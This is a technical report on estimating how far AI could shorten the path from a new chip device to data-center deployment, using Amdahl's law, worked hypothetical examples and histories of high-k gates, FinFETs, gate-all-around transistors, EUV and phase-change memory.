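# How far AI can shorten the path from a new computing device to data-center deployment

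## The seven stages and what counts as shortening them

Computers work by switching electric currents on and off with transistors. In a transistor, the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. An AI chip holds tens of billions of transistors. Chipmakers build chips in factories called fabs, on thin discs of silicon called wafers, each of which carries many copies of the same chip. Wong and Plummer (2023), in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, attribute most of the improvement in chips over the past fifty years to shrinking components, an approach now near its limit because each further step costs so much more. Researchers are therefore also looking for new kinds of device, such as memory cells that calculate or transistors made from materials a few atoms thick.

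The path from searching for a new computing device to running AI on it in a data center has seven stages: discovery, device design, process integration, circuit design, validation, manufacturing ramp and software adoption. AI greatly speeds up some of this work. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, collects vendors' reports of tenfold and even fiftyfold gains on particular chip-design tasks, but notes that none measures the schedule of a whole chip. Determining how much the whole path shortens requires first defining where each stage starts and ends.

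The example here is an imagined memory cell that stores a number as an electrical resistance and multiplies by that number when a current passes through it. Most of the computation in AI models is multiplication by stored numbers, so a chip full of these cells could save much of the energy that ordinary chips use to move data between memory and processor.

### From laboratory result to tape-out

In the discovery stage, researchers in university and corporate laboratories look for a material whose resistance they can set and which then keeps that setting. They make samples largely by hand. Panaman (2025) notes in *Bridging the lab-to-fab gap accelerates semiconductor innovation and commercialization* that they can fine-tune these samples over days or weeks. The stage ends when a laboratory has a single device that works repeatedly and measurements that another group can reproduce. The laboratory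 passes on only a recipe, a set of measurements and a few samples. A draft report from the NSF EDA Workshop (2021) observed that prototypes in university laboratories often contain no more than a few component devices.

In device design, engineers at a startup, a research consortium or a chipmaker turn the effect into a component with a specific shape, size and operating voltage. They simulate variants, build small arrays and trade one property against another, such as how fast the cell stores a number against how long it keeps it. The stage ends when the team has fixed a specification and its test arrays meet it. The next team receives that specification and a first mathematical model of how the cell behaves.

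Process integration turns a cell that works in a small array into one that a fab can make by the billion, alongside everything else on the chip. Fried (2017), in *Technology Development*, calls this period between single demonstrations and products with billions of transistors the "in between". A chipmaker's process engineers do most of this work. The process can have hundreds or thousands of steps, and a step that helps the new cell may damage something that an earlier step made. The engineers therefore work in learning cycles, in which they make test wafers, measure them and decide what to change. They track the yield, which is the share of manufactured chips (or, this early, of test circuits) that work. Laboratory habits do not carry over well because, as Panaman says, a fab needs results in seconds, while a laboratory could take days.

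Process integration ends with the process design kit, a set of documents that lets designers work without controlling the process themselves. The kit is issued by a foundry, a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs. *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026) lists the usual contents: layer definitions, device models, ready-made adjustable cells, layout rules and limits that protect reliability. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026), on superconducting quantum chips, describes the kit as a contract between designer and factory. Foundries often circulate early versions while the process is still changing, so the stage ends only with the first version on which the foundry will accept designs for products. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) treats the release of a kit as the mark of a technology that industry can use, a point that gallium nitride and silicon carbide reached roughly two decades after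 their first devices.

Circuit design can then begin. The designers often work for a "fabless" company, which designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) sets out the order of work for a course modeled on industrial practice. Designers start with a specification, describe the circuit in a hardware language, check that description against the specification (verification), and then produce a physical layout that obeys the design kit. They save time by reusing circuit blocks that have already worked on the same process. No such blocks exist yet for the imagined cell, so somebody has to design the circuits that write numbers into the cells and read results out. The stage ends at tape-out, when the company sends the finished layout to the foundry.

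### From tape-out to the data center

Validation starts at tape-out and includes the wait for the first wafers, since testing requires physical chips. Once chips arrive, engineers at the design company and its manufacturing partners have three jobs, which Wang distinguishes. They check whether the design works across its range of software, voltages and temperatures, develop the tests that will sort good chips from bad in production, and carry out qualification, the stress tests that show whether a process or chip will last its intended lifetime. Success at one job is not evidence of success at the others. For example, a chip can run every program correctly on the bench and still wear out in a year.

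If the chip has a fault that software cannot work around, the company corrects the design and the foundry makes the chip again, which is called a respin. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* puts the price of one advanced set of masks, the stencils that carry the pattern of each layer, at tens of millions of dollars, and says that a respin adds months to the schedule. The validation stage includes the time spent on every respin and ends only when the product passes qualification. It produces a design that the fab can manufacture repeatedly and a test program for it.

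"Qualification" can mean different things in other people's estimates. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), it means a machine's approval to perform a given operation on a given product, which is a much smaller matter than establishing a chip's lifetime. Foundries also qualify a process on test structures, sometimes before any customer has taped out a product. This report counts those tests as validation too, whenever they happen.

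During the manufacturing ramp, the fab and the companies that package and test its output go from the first qualified product to full volume at acceptable yield. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) offers a historical threshold for full volume: shipments above 10,000 units a month from a site using production tooling, with a second company starting production within three months. The 2003 edition also made customers' qualification of the product an explicit condition. This definition was meant to date whole generations of technology, so requiring a second company makes little sense for one firm's new AI chip. The volume threshold and the customer's approval carry over better, though an estimator should set the volume by what the intended data centers need.

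Software adoption is the last stage. The chip company's programmers write the compiler, which translates AI models into instructions for the chip, and the accompanying libraries. AI developers adapt their models, and data-center operators install the machines. Much of this can start on simulators and early samples, so only the work that remains once chips are available in volume adds to the total time. That work could be substantial for the imagined cell, because a stored resistance is never exact and models may need retraining to tolerate the errors. The stage, and the path, ends when the hardware runs production AI workloads at scale, so a demonstration of one model on one machine does not count.

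### Three starting points

Some new hardware can skip the early stages. A new chip on an existing process, such as the next model of an ordinary AI accelerator, uses existing transistors and an existing design kit, so its path begins at circuit design. The manufacturing steps are mostly familiar too. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* reports that products of the same technology share around 90% of their process flow, and products of different technologies share around 50%.

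Other devices need a few steps added to a process that a fab already runs. The imagined cell is one of these if the fab can use equipment it owns to deposit the cell's material among the metal wires above the finished transistors. Adding a few steps can still be hard. Wong and Plummer note that specialty technologies such as embedded memory take significant effort to develop and qualify, even though they derive from older logic processes.

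A device needs a new process when its materials, temperatures or structure rule out most of an existing one. GlobalFoundries' *Building what comes next*, a foundry's account of its own startup program, divides startups into those building products on a proven platform and those whose underlying technology is still maturing. That division suits a foundry, but an estimator also needs to divide the maturing technologies by how much of the existing process they can keep. Transistors made from atom-thin materials are hard to classify this way. One proposal in *Chips in the Flatland* is to build them on top of finished silicon circuits, to complement silicon rather than replace it. They may need only added steps if a fab can do this with its present tools, but much more if it requires new equipment and a new flow.

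| Stage, and the event that ends it | New chip, existing process | Existing process, a few added steps | New process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: a reproducible working device | Already done | Required | Required |
| Device design: a specification that test arrays meet | Already done | Required | Required |
| Process integration: a design kit open to product designs | Already done | The added steps and their side effects | Most or all of the flow |
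| Circuit design: tape-out | Required; many proven blocks | Required; new blocks around the device | Required; few proven blocks |
| Validation: the product passes qualification | The product | The product and the added steps | The product and the whole process |
| Manufacturing ramp: target volume at acceptable yield | A line with known yield | A known line with new sources of faults | A new or heavily changed line |
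| Software adoption: production AI workloads at scale | Required | Required | Required |

An estimate that starts from an existing laboratory result excludes the discovery stage. The amount of work in the software stage depends on how the chip is programmed, regardless of how it is manufactured. A chip with transistors made from an exotic material could run existing software unchanged, while an unusual circuit made from ordinary transistors might need years of programming.

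### Time, effort, cost and throughput

Elapsed time is calendar time from start to finish. Engineering effort is hours of work, cost is money spent, and throughput is the number of units finished per month. People report improvements in all four as "acceleration". The end-to-end speedup is the old elapsed time of the whole path divided by the new, so it depends only on elapsed time.

A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes three months to process each one has 30,000 in process at any moment. Suppose better equipment scheduling lets it start and finish 10,500 a month, with 31,500 in process. Throughput rises by 5%, but each wafer still spends three months in the plant (31,500 ÷ 10,500), so a team waiting for its first test chips gets them no sooner. A 5% gain is realistic. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that associates AI in selected fab operations with 3–5% more equipment throughput.

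Effort can also be a misleading measure of elapsed time. SemiAnalysis reports that verification takes up to 70% of the effort in a chip project, but its share of the schedule may be smaller because many engineers verify in parallel. Halving their hours would save a lot of money but might barely bring tape-out forward if the team is waiting for something else. A customer can also pay a fab to process its wafers ahead of others, which raises the cost but shortens the elapsed time.

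Even when a task really takes less elapsed time, its stage may not get shorter. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported that certain mask calculations ran 40 to 60 times faster. Wang accepts that figure for the calculations but does not extend it to the fab, where the wafers still pass through the same machines.

For a stage to count as shortened, the standard at its end must also stay the same, because a company that drops half its stress tests will finish validation early and leave its customers to find the faults. The end event must stay the same too. In scenarios with openly hypothetical inputs, Wang applies one set of stage gains to different kinds of project and gets a speedup of 1.83 for a reusable circuit design completed entirely in software, but 1.47 for a custom chip carried through to a qualified device. Neither number is a forecast, but without the end points a reader could mistake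 them for two forecasts, one more optimistic than the other.

### Why the estimate matters

Forecasts of AI progress often depend on how much computing power developers will have, which depends partly on when new kinds of hardware could add to it. Suppose, for illustration, that the path from laboratory result to data center takes twelve years and that AI cuts it to eight. A device first shown in 2026 would reach data centers in 2034 instead of 2038. Someone who applied a vendor's figure of a fiftyfold speedup to the whole path would expect the device in about three months.

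The date also matters to regulators, because they write their rules around today's chips. The US export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) relies on a chip's manufacturing generation and transistor count because manufacturers can verify these, while a customer may misstate performance. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, the transistor limit starts at 30 billion and rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. This schedule makes sense as long as transistor counts keep tracking performance, but a chip built from the imagined cells might do a lot of AI work with fewer transistors on an older process.

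Limits on performance have a related weakness. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for exports to China of chips below set levels of processing performance and memory bandwidth. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The bandwidth limit covers traffic to conventional memory, which the imagined chip would mostly avoid. The processing limit might still apply to it, depending on how officials count operations inside a memory cell. They would have ample time to settle that question if such chips are fifteen years away, but not if they are five years away.

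The feasibility of some proposed controls also depends on timing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews mechanisms that governments might require inside AI chips, including meters that count the computation a chip performs. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely enough, and argues that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough for the controls to work for about the same length of time. A shorter hardware path would bring the meters sooner, but it would also bring sooner any new device that companies outside today's small group of manufacturers can make.

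## Calculating the end-to-end speedup

Almost every estimate of this kind uses a calculation from Amdahl (1967). Amdahl doubted that running many processors in parallel could make computers much faster, because about 40% of the instructions in practical programs were data-management "housekeeping" that had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve this work but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. Halving it would leave 20% of the original load, so the machine could run at most five times as fast even if everything else took no time. Cutting it to a third would raise the limit to 7.5 times. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

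The paper contains no equations, but the argument is easy to write as one. Take a path whose stages follow one another. Stage i used to take tᵢ years and now runs sᵢ times as fast, so it takes tᵢ/sᵢ years. The old path took T years, the sum of all the tᵢ. The end-to-end speedup S is the old total divided by the new one:

S = T ÷ (t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ)

A stage that AI does not affect has a speedup of 1. If AI cut the time for all the other stages to zero, their terms would be zero and the speedup would reach its ceiling, which is T divided by the years in the unaffected stages. If the stages AI speeds up took a fraction f of the original time, the ceiling is 1/(1 − f). In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy applies this to commercial aviation and guesses that AI could address about 30% of what slows the industry down. Even perfect AI would then speed it up only about 1.4 times,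 since manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and set up production lines.

Each sᵢ must be the speedup of a whole stage, and the same arithmetic applies inside the stage. In an example from Wang, engineers spend 20% of their time writing a design change and the rest getting it checked and accepted. A tool that makes the writing 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.23 times faster. For a stage to run ten times faster, AI must speed up activities that took at least 90% of its original elapsed time, counting any waiting and reviews.

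### A constructed 15-year path

The durations below are invented to show the arithmetic. They add up to 15 years. Suppose AI makes discovery, device design and circuit design ten times faster and leaves the other four stages unchanged.

| Stage | Old path (years) | Three stages 10x faster | Three stages take no time | Three stages 10x faster, process integration halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
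| Device design | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Process integration | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Circuit design | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Validation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Manufacturing ramp | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Software adoption | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 15 | 9.15 | 8.5 | 7.15 |
| End-to-end speedup | 1 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.10 |

Speeding up three of the seven stages tenfold makes the whole path only 1.64 times as fast. Averaging the seven stage speedups would give 4.9, which is far too high because a stage that has become very short adds little to the new total.

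The table also shows where further effort would save the most time. Once the three stages run ten times faster, they take a total of 0.65 years, so speeding them up further can save at most that much. Halving the time for process integration saves two years. For any stage, further speedup can save at most the time the stage still takes, tᵢ/sᵢ.

A large end-to-end speedup requires gains in almost every stage. To make this path five times faster, all seven stages would have to fit into three years. Even if discovery, device design and circuit design took no time, the other four would have to run 2.8 times faster, shrinking from 8.5 years to three. For a tenfold speedup, they would have to run 5.7 times faster.

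### Tasks that overlap

The formula assumes that each stage starts when the one before it ends. In real projects, some tasks run in parallel, so the finish date depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence. To find it, an estimator lists the tasks and their dependencies, then adds up the durations along each chain. The estimator then has to repeat the calculation with the durations expected with AI, because a different chain may have become the longest.

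Suppose the circuit designers in the 15-year path can start a year early, using a preliminary version of the process design kit, but cannot tape out until the final version arrives. Only the last six months of their work now come after the kit, so the path takes 14 years without AI. If AI makes circuit design ten times faster, they finish in about two months and then wait ten months for the kit. The path shortens to 13.5 years. The serial formula gives a saving of 1.35 years, but the real saving is half a year. Making circuit design only 1.5 times faster would save the same half year.

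Overlapping work can therefore shorten the path before AI is applied, while reducing the further speedup from AI. Wang makes the same point about design tools, writing that a faster tool may not change the schedule at all if the current tool's output already waits for a mandatory review.

### Respins and queues

A single duration for validation obscures the difference between chips that work the first time and chips that need a respin. Wang accounts for this by starting with the time for a chip that works the first time, then adding the probability of each possible respin multiplied by the delay it would cause. Suppose validation takes 0.7 years without a respin, and there is a 40% chance of a respin that adds nine months. The expected delay is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 years, which brings the stage to the one year in the table. These figures are also invented.

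If AI-assisted checking halves the chance of a respin from 40% to 20%, the expected duration of validation falls to 0.85 years, a stage speedup of 1.18, even though wafer processing and stress tests take as long as before. If designers instead use AI to rush to tape-out and the chance of a respin doubles to 80%, validation takes 1.3 years on average, and they lose 0.3 of the 1.35 years they saved in circuit design.

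The average is useful for comparing plans, but no single project will take the average time. With the original 40% chance, the path takes either 14.7 or 15.45 years. A forecast for one device should give both dates and the odds.

Speeding up one stage can also slow down the next by creating a queue. AI can propose new materials or device shapes far faster than laboratories can make and measure them. Suppose a laboratory has three test stations and each candidate occupies one for half a month, so it can test six candidates a month. Researchers used to send it four a month. With AI they send 12, and the backlog grows by six every month. After a year, 72 candidates are waiting, and a new one will wait a year to be tested.

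Wang's condition for avoiding this is that the load on the stations must stay below 1. The load is the number of candidates sent for testing each month, multiplied by the time each test takes in months and divided by the number of stations. In the example it rises from 0.67 to 2. Delays become serious well before the load reaches 1. In the standard model of a single station with random arrivals and random test times, the average time from arrival to result is the average test time divided by (1 − load). If tests take half a month on average, results take an average of a month and a half at a load of 0.67 and five months at 0.9.

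The laboratory can keep its old load by testing only the best four of the 12 candidates. The gain from AI then depends on how much better it picks candidates than people did, rather than on how many it proposes. Anthropic has run into a similar limit in software, where human code review became the constraint as the company's AI wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

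The formula represents a queue as a stage speedup below 1. If an influx of new candidates makes process integration take 10% longer, the end-to-end speedup in the main example drops from 1.64 to 1.57.

### Speedups that grow during the work

AI tools will change over a path that takes many years. One way to account for this is to measure each stage in years of work at the old pace, then calculate how long the team will take as its tools improve. For example, a stage might contain four years of work at the old pace. If the team starts at that pace and speeds up linearly, working twice as fast after one year and three times as fast after two, it completes x + x²/2 years' worth of work in x years. Setting this equal to 4 gives x = 2, so the stage takes two years instead of four. Its speedup is 2, the average of the starting and final pace.

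If the same rising pace applies to the three accelerated stages of the 15-year path and the other stages are unchanged, the whole path takes 11 years, a speedup of 1.36. Discovery and device design take 2.3 years instead of five. Process integration still takes four years. Circuit design begins in the seventh year, when the pace is 7.3 times the old one, and takes about ten weeks. Tenfold gains from the first day would give a speedup of 1.64. The speedup here is lower because the longest accelerated stage comes first, when the tools are weakest. AI might improve faster than this, but applying the tools of 2030 to laboratory work done in 2027 would overestimate the speedup.

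Forecasts of AI research use the same method. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long people alone would take to get from one level of AI capability to the next, then let the pace rise along the way. For one step, they assume that people would most likely need about four years and that AI multiplies the pace by 5 at the start and 25 at the end. Their simulation gives a median of 0.3 years for that step. The forecast mainly covers software, partly because better hardware designs take so long to produce at scale.

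### Wang's scenarios for a finished chip

Wang's model adds a term, h, to the serial formula for the extra time needed to manage and check AI-generated designs, measured as a fraction of the old schedule. The new schedule, as a fraction of the old, is h plus the sum of each part's share of the old time divided by that part's speedup. The table gives the inputs for taking a custom chip from specification to a qualified device, with scenarios for roughly 2027 to 2031.

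| Part of the project | Share of old time | Speedup, conservative | Speedup, central | Speedup, stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and writing the design | 15% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 1.30 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 20% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Testing and qualifying the finished device | 10% | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
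| Whole project, with 3% overhead | 100% | 1.16 | 1.47 | 2.00 |

Wang's inputs are hypothetical. The shares are not industry medians, the speedups were not extrapolated from vendors' results, and the three scenarios are not a confidence interval.

The model is still useful for seeing which inputs matter. AI tools for writing and checking designs have improved quickly, so some readers will find the stretch speedups for those tasks too low. Setting both tasks to zero time in the stretch scenario raises the end-to-end speedup from 2.00 to 2.55. A larger speedup would require faster physical checks, fabrication and qualification. The overhead also matters more as the other steps get shorter: it lowers the conservative speedup from 1.20 to 1.16 and the stretch speedup from 2.13 to 2.00.

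Wang's project covers roughly two of the seven stages, circuit design and validation, which take 2.5 of the 15 years in the constructed path. Speeding up those stages by a factor of 1.47 saves 0.8 years, which makes the whole path 1.06 times as fast. Even the stretch scenario yields only 1.09. The overall speedup is larger for a chip on an existing process, because it skips the first three stages, and circuit design and validation make up much more of its schedule.

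### When the shares and the work change

Critics have long objected that Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, with a fixed split between sequential and parallel work. Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. In three physics and engineering programs, the sequential part took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. Amdahl's formula would have limited them to speedups of about 110 to 200, but Gustafson's group measured 1,016 to 1,021 because it had made the problems bigger to suit the machine, and the sequential part had barely grown. Lu's *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) shows that Gustafson's result fits the original formula if the parallel share of the work rises with the size of the machine.

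Gustafson, whom engineers often cite as the optimistic answer to Amdahl, observed that people given a faster computer usually keep the running time the same and solve a larger problem. A chip company could likewise use faster design tools to attempt a more complicated chip on the same schedule, or a laboratory could screen ten times as many materials in the same three years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models human effort in AI-assisted work, describes the same choice for AI agents, which can take on more routine problems instead of finishing a fixed set sooner. These choices may improve the hardware, but they don't make it arrive earlier, so the serial formula is too optimistic about the launch date where companies are likely to make them.

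The formula gives too pessimistic an estimate when progress in a fast stage reduces the amount of work in a slow one, unless the estimator counts the avoided work in the slow stage's speedup. Suppose the four years of process integration consist of 16 learning cycles of three months each. AI may be unable to process wafers faster, but if better simulation helps engineers choose which wafers to make, they might need only eight cycles, and the stage would take two years. The stage speedup would then be 2, not 1, even though each cycle still takes three months.

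Kokotajlo and Lifland rely heavily on effects of this kind. They suppose that AI writes research code about 100 times faster and estimate that AI research as a whole would go five times faster. With fixed shares, coding would have to take up 81% of the schedule to produce that result. They base their estimate on guesses about how researchers would use the abundant coding labor to make experiments more efficient, by running smaller trials where possible, losing fewer runs to bugs, and giving more computing power to whichever project needs it next. The individual guesses are plausible but not based on measurements. They range from 1.1 to 3 and multiply to about 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5.

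There is a little evidence from practice. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers had spent half their time coding and could not use more code without doing proportionately more of everything else, their code output could at most have doubled. Kwa concludes that researchers can use more code without increasing their other work in proportion, and puts the gain in their output at around 2.5 times. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08, which may not exceed the limit of 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the approach altogether.

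AI can also free up money for the slow tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on tasks machines can do. If the machines become infinitely productive, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.5. But the laboratory can then move that third of its budget to the remaining tasks, which increases their funding by half. In the model, this makes those tasks 1.5 times faster, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Hardware developers would probably gain less, because money can buy more engineers, test wafers and priority in the fab, but a wafer still has to go through hundreds of steps in order.

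*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, has prompted a dispute over how far such workarounds can go. A critical essay, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objects that speedups in the hundreds or thousands require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of research. The essay quotes the forecasters' reply that choosing experiments better can more than double progress, even if running them takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic withdrew part of the objection because commenters had pointed out that the forecast defines its milestones by what AI can do at its weakest research skill. An AI that left some research task as a bottleneck would therefore not have reached the milestone. The critic still doubted that AI could get such large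 gains from limited computing power and data.

That concession does not apply to new hardware, because depositing a film or stressing a chip for weeks takes time even if the AI is defined as better at everything. AI can, however, reduce how often engineers have to repeat these steps. Amdahl acknowledged in his 1967 paper that designers had overcome each earlier bottleneck, although nobody could easily foresee how. An estimator who expects the same in process integration should name the mechanism, such as fewer learning cycles, and quantify its effect.

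## How long past devices took

The 15-year path in the last section used invented durations. Real durations have to come from devices that have already reached production. For each device, an estimator needs four dates: the first working demonstration, the start of serious industrial development, the first product and the start of volume production. Companies announce the last two, though loosely. They seldom announce when they assign a team to a device, so the date when serious development began often comes from an engineer's recollections years later.

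### High-k metal gates

A thin insulating layer separates a transistor's gate, which controls the current, from the channel, the strip of silicon that carries it. By 2003 chipmakers had thinned that layer to five atoms, and electrons were leaking through it. A "high-k" material gives the gate the same control through a thicker layer, which leaks less. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), written by four of the Intel engineers responsible for the switch to high-k materials, gives the fullest account, with dates, of how it happened.

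Intel and its rivals began looking for such a material in the mid-1990s, according to the article's text, but its timeline puts the start in the late 1990s, which would shorten the total by two or three years. For the first two years every candidate worked poorly, because the usual ways of depositing the film left gaps where charge got stuck. The researchers got stable results only after switching to atomic layer deposition, then a new technique, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Transistors with the new insulator were slow and hard to turn on. Using simulations and experiments, the team traced this to the silicon gate, so it also had to find two metals to replace it, one for each type of transistor on a chip. It built its first complete transistors in mid-2003, on a manufacturing process that was already three years old. That November, Intel (2003) announced that it had identified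 the materials.

After that the work went faster. The project moved from research to development in the second half of 2003, and by late 2004 the engineers had enough data for Intel to commit its whole next generation of processors to the new transistor. A memory test chip with more than a billion transistors worked in January 2006, the first processors worked in January 2007, and volume production began late that year. The effort took about 12 years, and Intel had no complete working device for the first eight.

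SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor* says that the rest of the industry followed Intel three years later, although Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* notes that NEC already had high-k technology in some application-specific chips. For a company that depended on foundries, the total time would have been about 15 years.

### FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors

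In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. The IEEE dates the first such device to 1989, at Hitachi's central research laboratory. Researchers at Berkeley later named the design and did the most to advance it. Chenming Hu, a coinventor of the FinFET, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011) that DARPA, the US defense research agency, asked in 1996 for ideas for transistors smaller than 25 nanometers. His group won a contract in 1997 and published its device in 1999, and Intel invited him to visit within months.

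Intel's next steps are harder to date. *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011) quotes Mark Bohr, who mentions only internal research "in the 2000s". Intel announced its first FinFET processors in May 2011 and planned volume production by the end of that year. FinFETs are still the mainstream. *台积电2026年Q2营收402亿美元超预期，毛利率67.7%但AI叙事难满意* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer FinFET process brought in 30% of the foundry's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and that TSMC's main customers had moved nearly all their AI chips to it.

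In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides. The idea is slightly older than the FinFET. Wikipedia's *List of semiconductor scale examples* credits a Toshiba team with a device in December 1988. Berkeley Lab made one from chemically grown silicon wires in 2006. The versions now in production use stacked horizontal sheets, which Intel calls ribbons. Three companies developed them in different ways.

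Samsung released a preview of its 3nm design kit in May 2019 and announced "initial production" in June 2022. AnandTech's *Samsung Starts 3nm Production* noted that this wording did not specify how many chips the company could make, or at what yield. SemiAnalysis, citing yield problems, expected high-volume chips only in 2024, from a second version of the process.

Intel assigned a group to explore its RibbonFET transistor in 2018, and the transistor reached manufacturing almost seven years later, according to Intel's *Device Engineering* (2025). The company announced the finished design kit in August 2024. By then, Intel (2024) reported, its first two processors with the transistor were running operating systems, less than two quarters after tape-out, so Intel's designers had evidently taped them out before the kit was final. In October 2025, Intel (2025) said that the first of these processors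 was in production, with high volume due by the end of the year and broad sales from January 2026. The manufacturing process was still maturing in October 2026, when Hsiao's *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026) described work for outside customers as unfinished.

TSMC began volume production of 2nm chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) reported. The process brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to 蘇's Newtalk report, *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (2026). AMD's MI450, an AI chip, is one of the early products made with this process.

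### A lithography tool, a memory and a device still waiting

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which the most advanced fabs now depend on, prints circuit patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used (13.5 nanometers instead of 193). By the usual account, researchers at the Japanese company NTT reported the first images in 1986. Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium with US national laboratories in 1997, and the Dutch company ASML shipped pre-production machines from 2010. Samsung started making chips with EUV in 2018, and TSMC did so in volume in 2019. Both wanted it sooner, but for years the light sources were too weak to print wafers at a useful rate, so fabs exposed each fine layer several times with the older light instead.

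Phase-change memory is closely related to the imagined cell from the first section. Heat switches a spot of material between a glassy and a crystalline state, and the cell stores data as the difference in resistance. Engineers described a 256-bit chip in 1970, but other memories were cheaper and kept improving. Most of the industry ignored the idea until Intel licensed it in 2000. The first commercial chips appeared around 2010, and Micron announced volume production for phones in 2012. Intel sold a related memory, Optane, to data centers from 2017 and gave up the business in 2022. Phase-change memory is still used in a few specialized products.

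Carbon nanotube transistors replace the silicon channel with rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometer wide. According to a 2021 article in Semiconductor Engineering, Delft University of Technology and IBM separately made the first ones in 1998, IBM made its first circuit from them in 2006, and a DARPA program to develop them began in 2018. In that program, the foundry SkyWater worked on making nanotube transistors in an existing fab with 90-nanometer technology, but it had not announced a production date when the article appeared. A chip with a billion transistors might need three billion nearly identical tubes, and H.-S. Philip Wong of Stanford told the magazine that nobody had yet made them uniform enough. As of 2026, nanotube transistors are still not used in volume logic production.

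### The baseline table

| Case | First demonstration | Serious industrial development | First product | Volume production | Years, demonstration to volume | Years, industrial start to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gates, Intel | 2003 (complete transistors) | Mid-1990s | Late 2007 | Late 2007 | 4 | 12 |
| FinFET, Intel | 1989 | About 2000, not firmly dated | 2011–12 | End of 2011 | 22 | About 11 |
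| Gate-all-around, Samsung | 1988 | Before 2019 | 2022 | 2024 (forecast) | About 36 | More than 5 |
| Gate-all-around, Intel | 1988 | 2018 | End of 2025 | End of 2025 (planned) | 37 | 7–8 |
| Gate-all-around, TSMC | 1988 | Not public | By mid-2026 | Late 2025 | 37 | Unknown |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 1997 | 2018 | 2019 | 33 | 22 |
| Phase-change memory | 1970 | 2000 | About 2010 | 2012 | 42 | 12 |
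| Carbon nanotube logic | 1998 | 2018 | None | None | 28 so far | 8 so far |

The next table partly splits these totals among the seven stages. A cell marked "joint" shares the figure to its left because no public record shows where one stage ended and the next began. The table omits EUV because a lithography machine does not pass through stages such as circuit design, and it omits TSMC's process because the company has published too few dates.

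| Case, and start of the count | Discovery | Device design | Process integration | Circuit design | Validation | Manufacturing ramp | Software adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k, Intel, mid-1990s | 8 | 3.5 | Joint | Joint | At least 0.8 | End not recorded | None needed |
| FinFET, Intel, 1989 | Already done | 22 | Joint | Joint | Joint | End not recorded | None needed |
| Gate-all-around, Samsung, 2019 | Already done | 3 | Joint | Joint | Joint | About 2 (forecast) | None needed |
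| Gate-all-around, Intel, 2018 | Already done | About 6 | Joint | Joint | Under 2 | Began late 2025 | None needed |
| Phase-change memory, 1970 | Already done | 42 | Joint | Joint | Joint | End not recorded | Not recorded |
| Carbon nanotube logic, 1998 | Already done | 28 so far | Joint | Not reached for products | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

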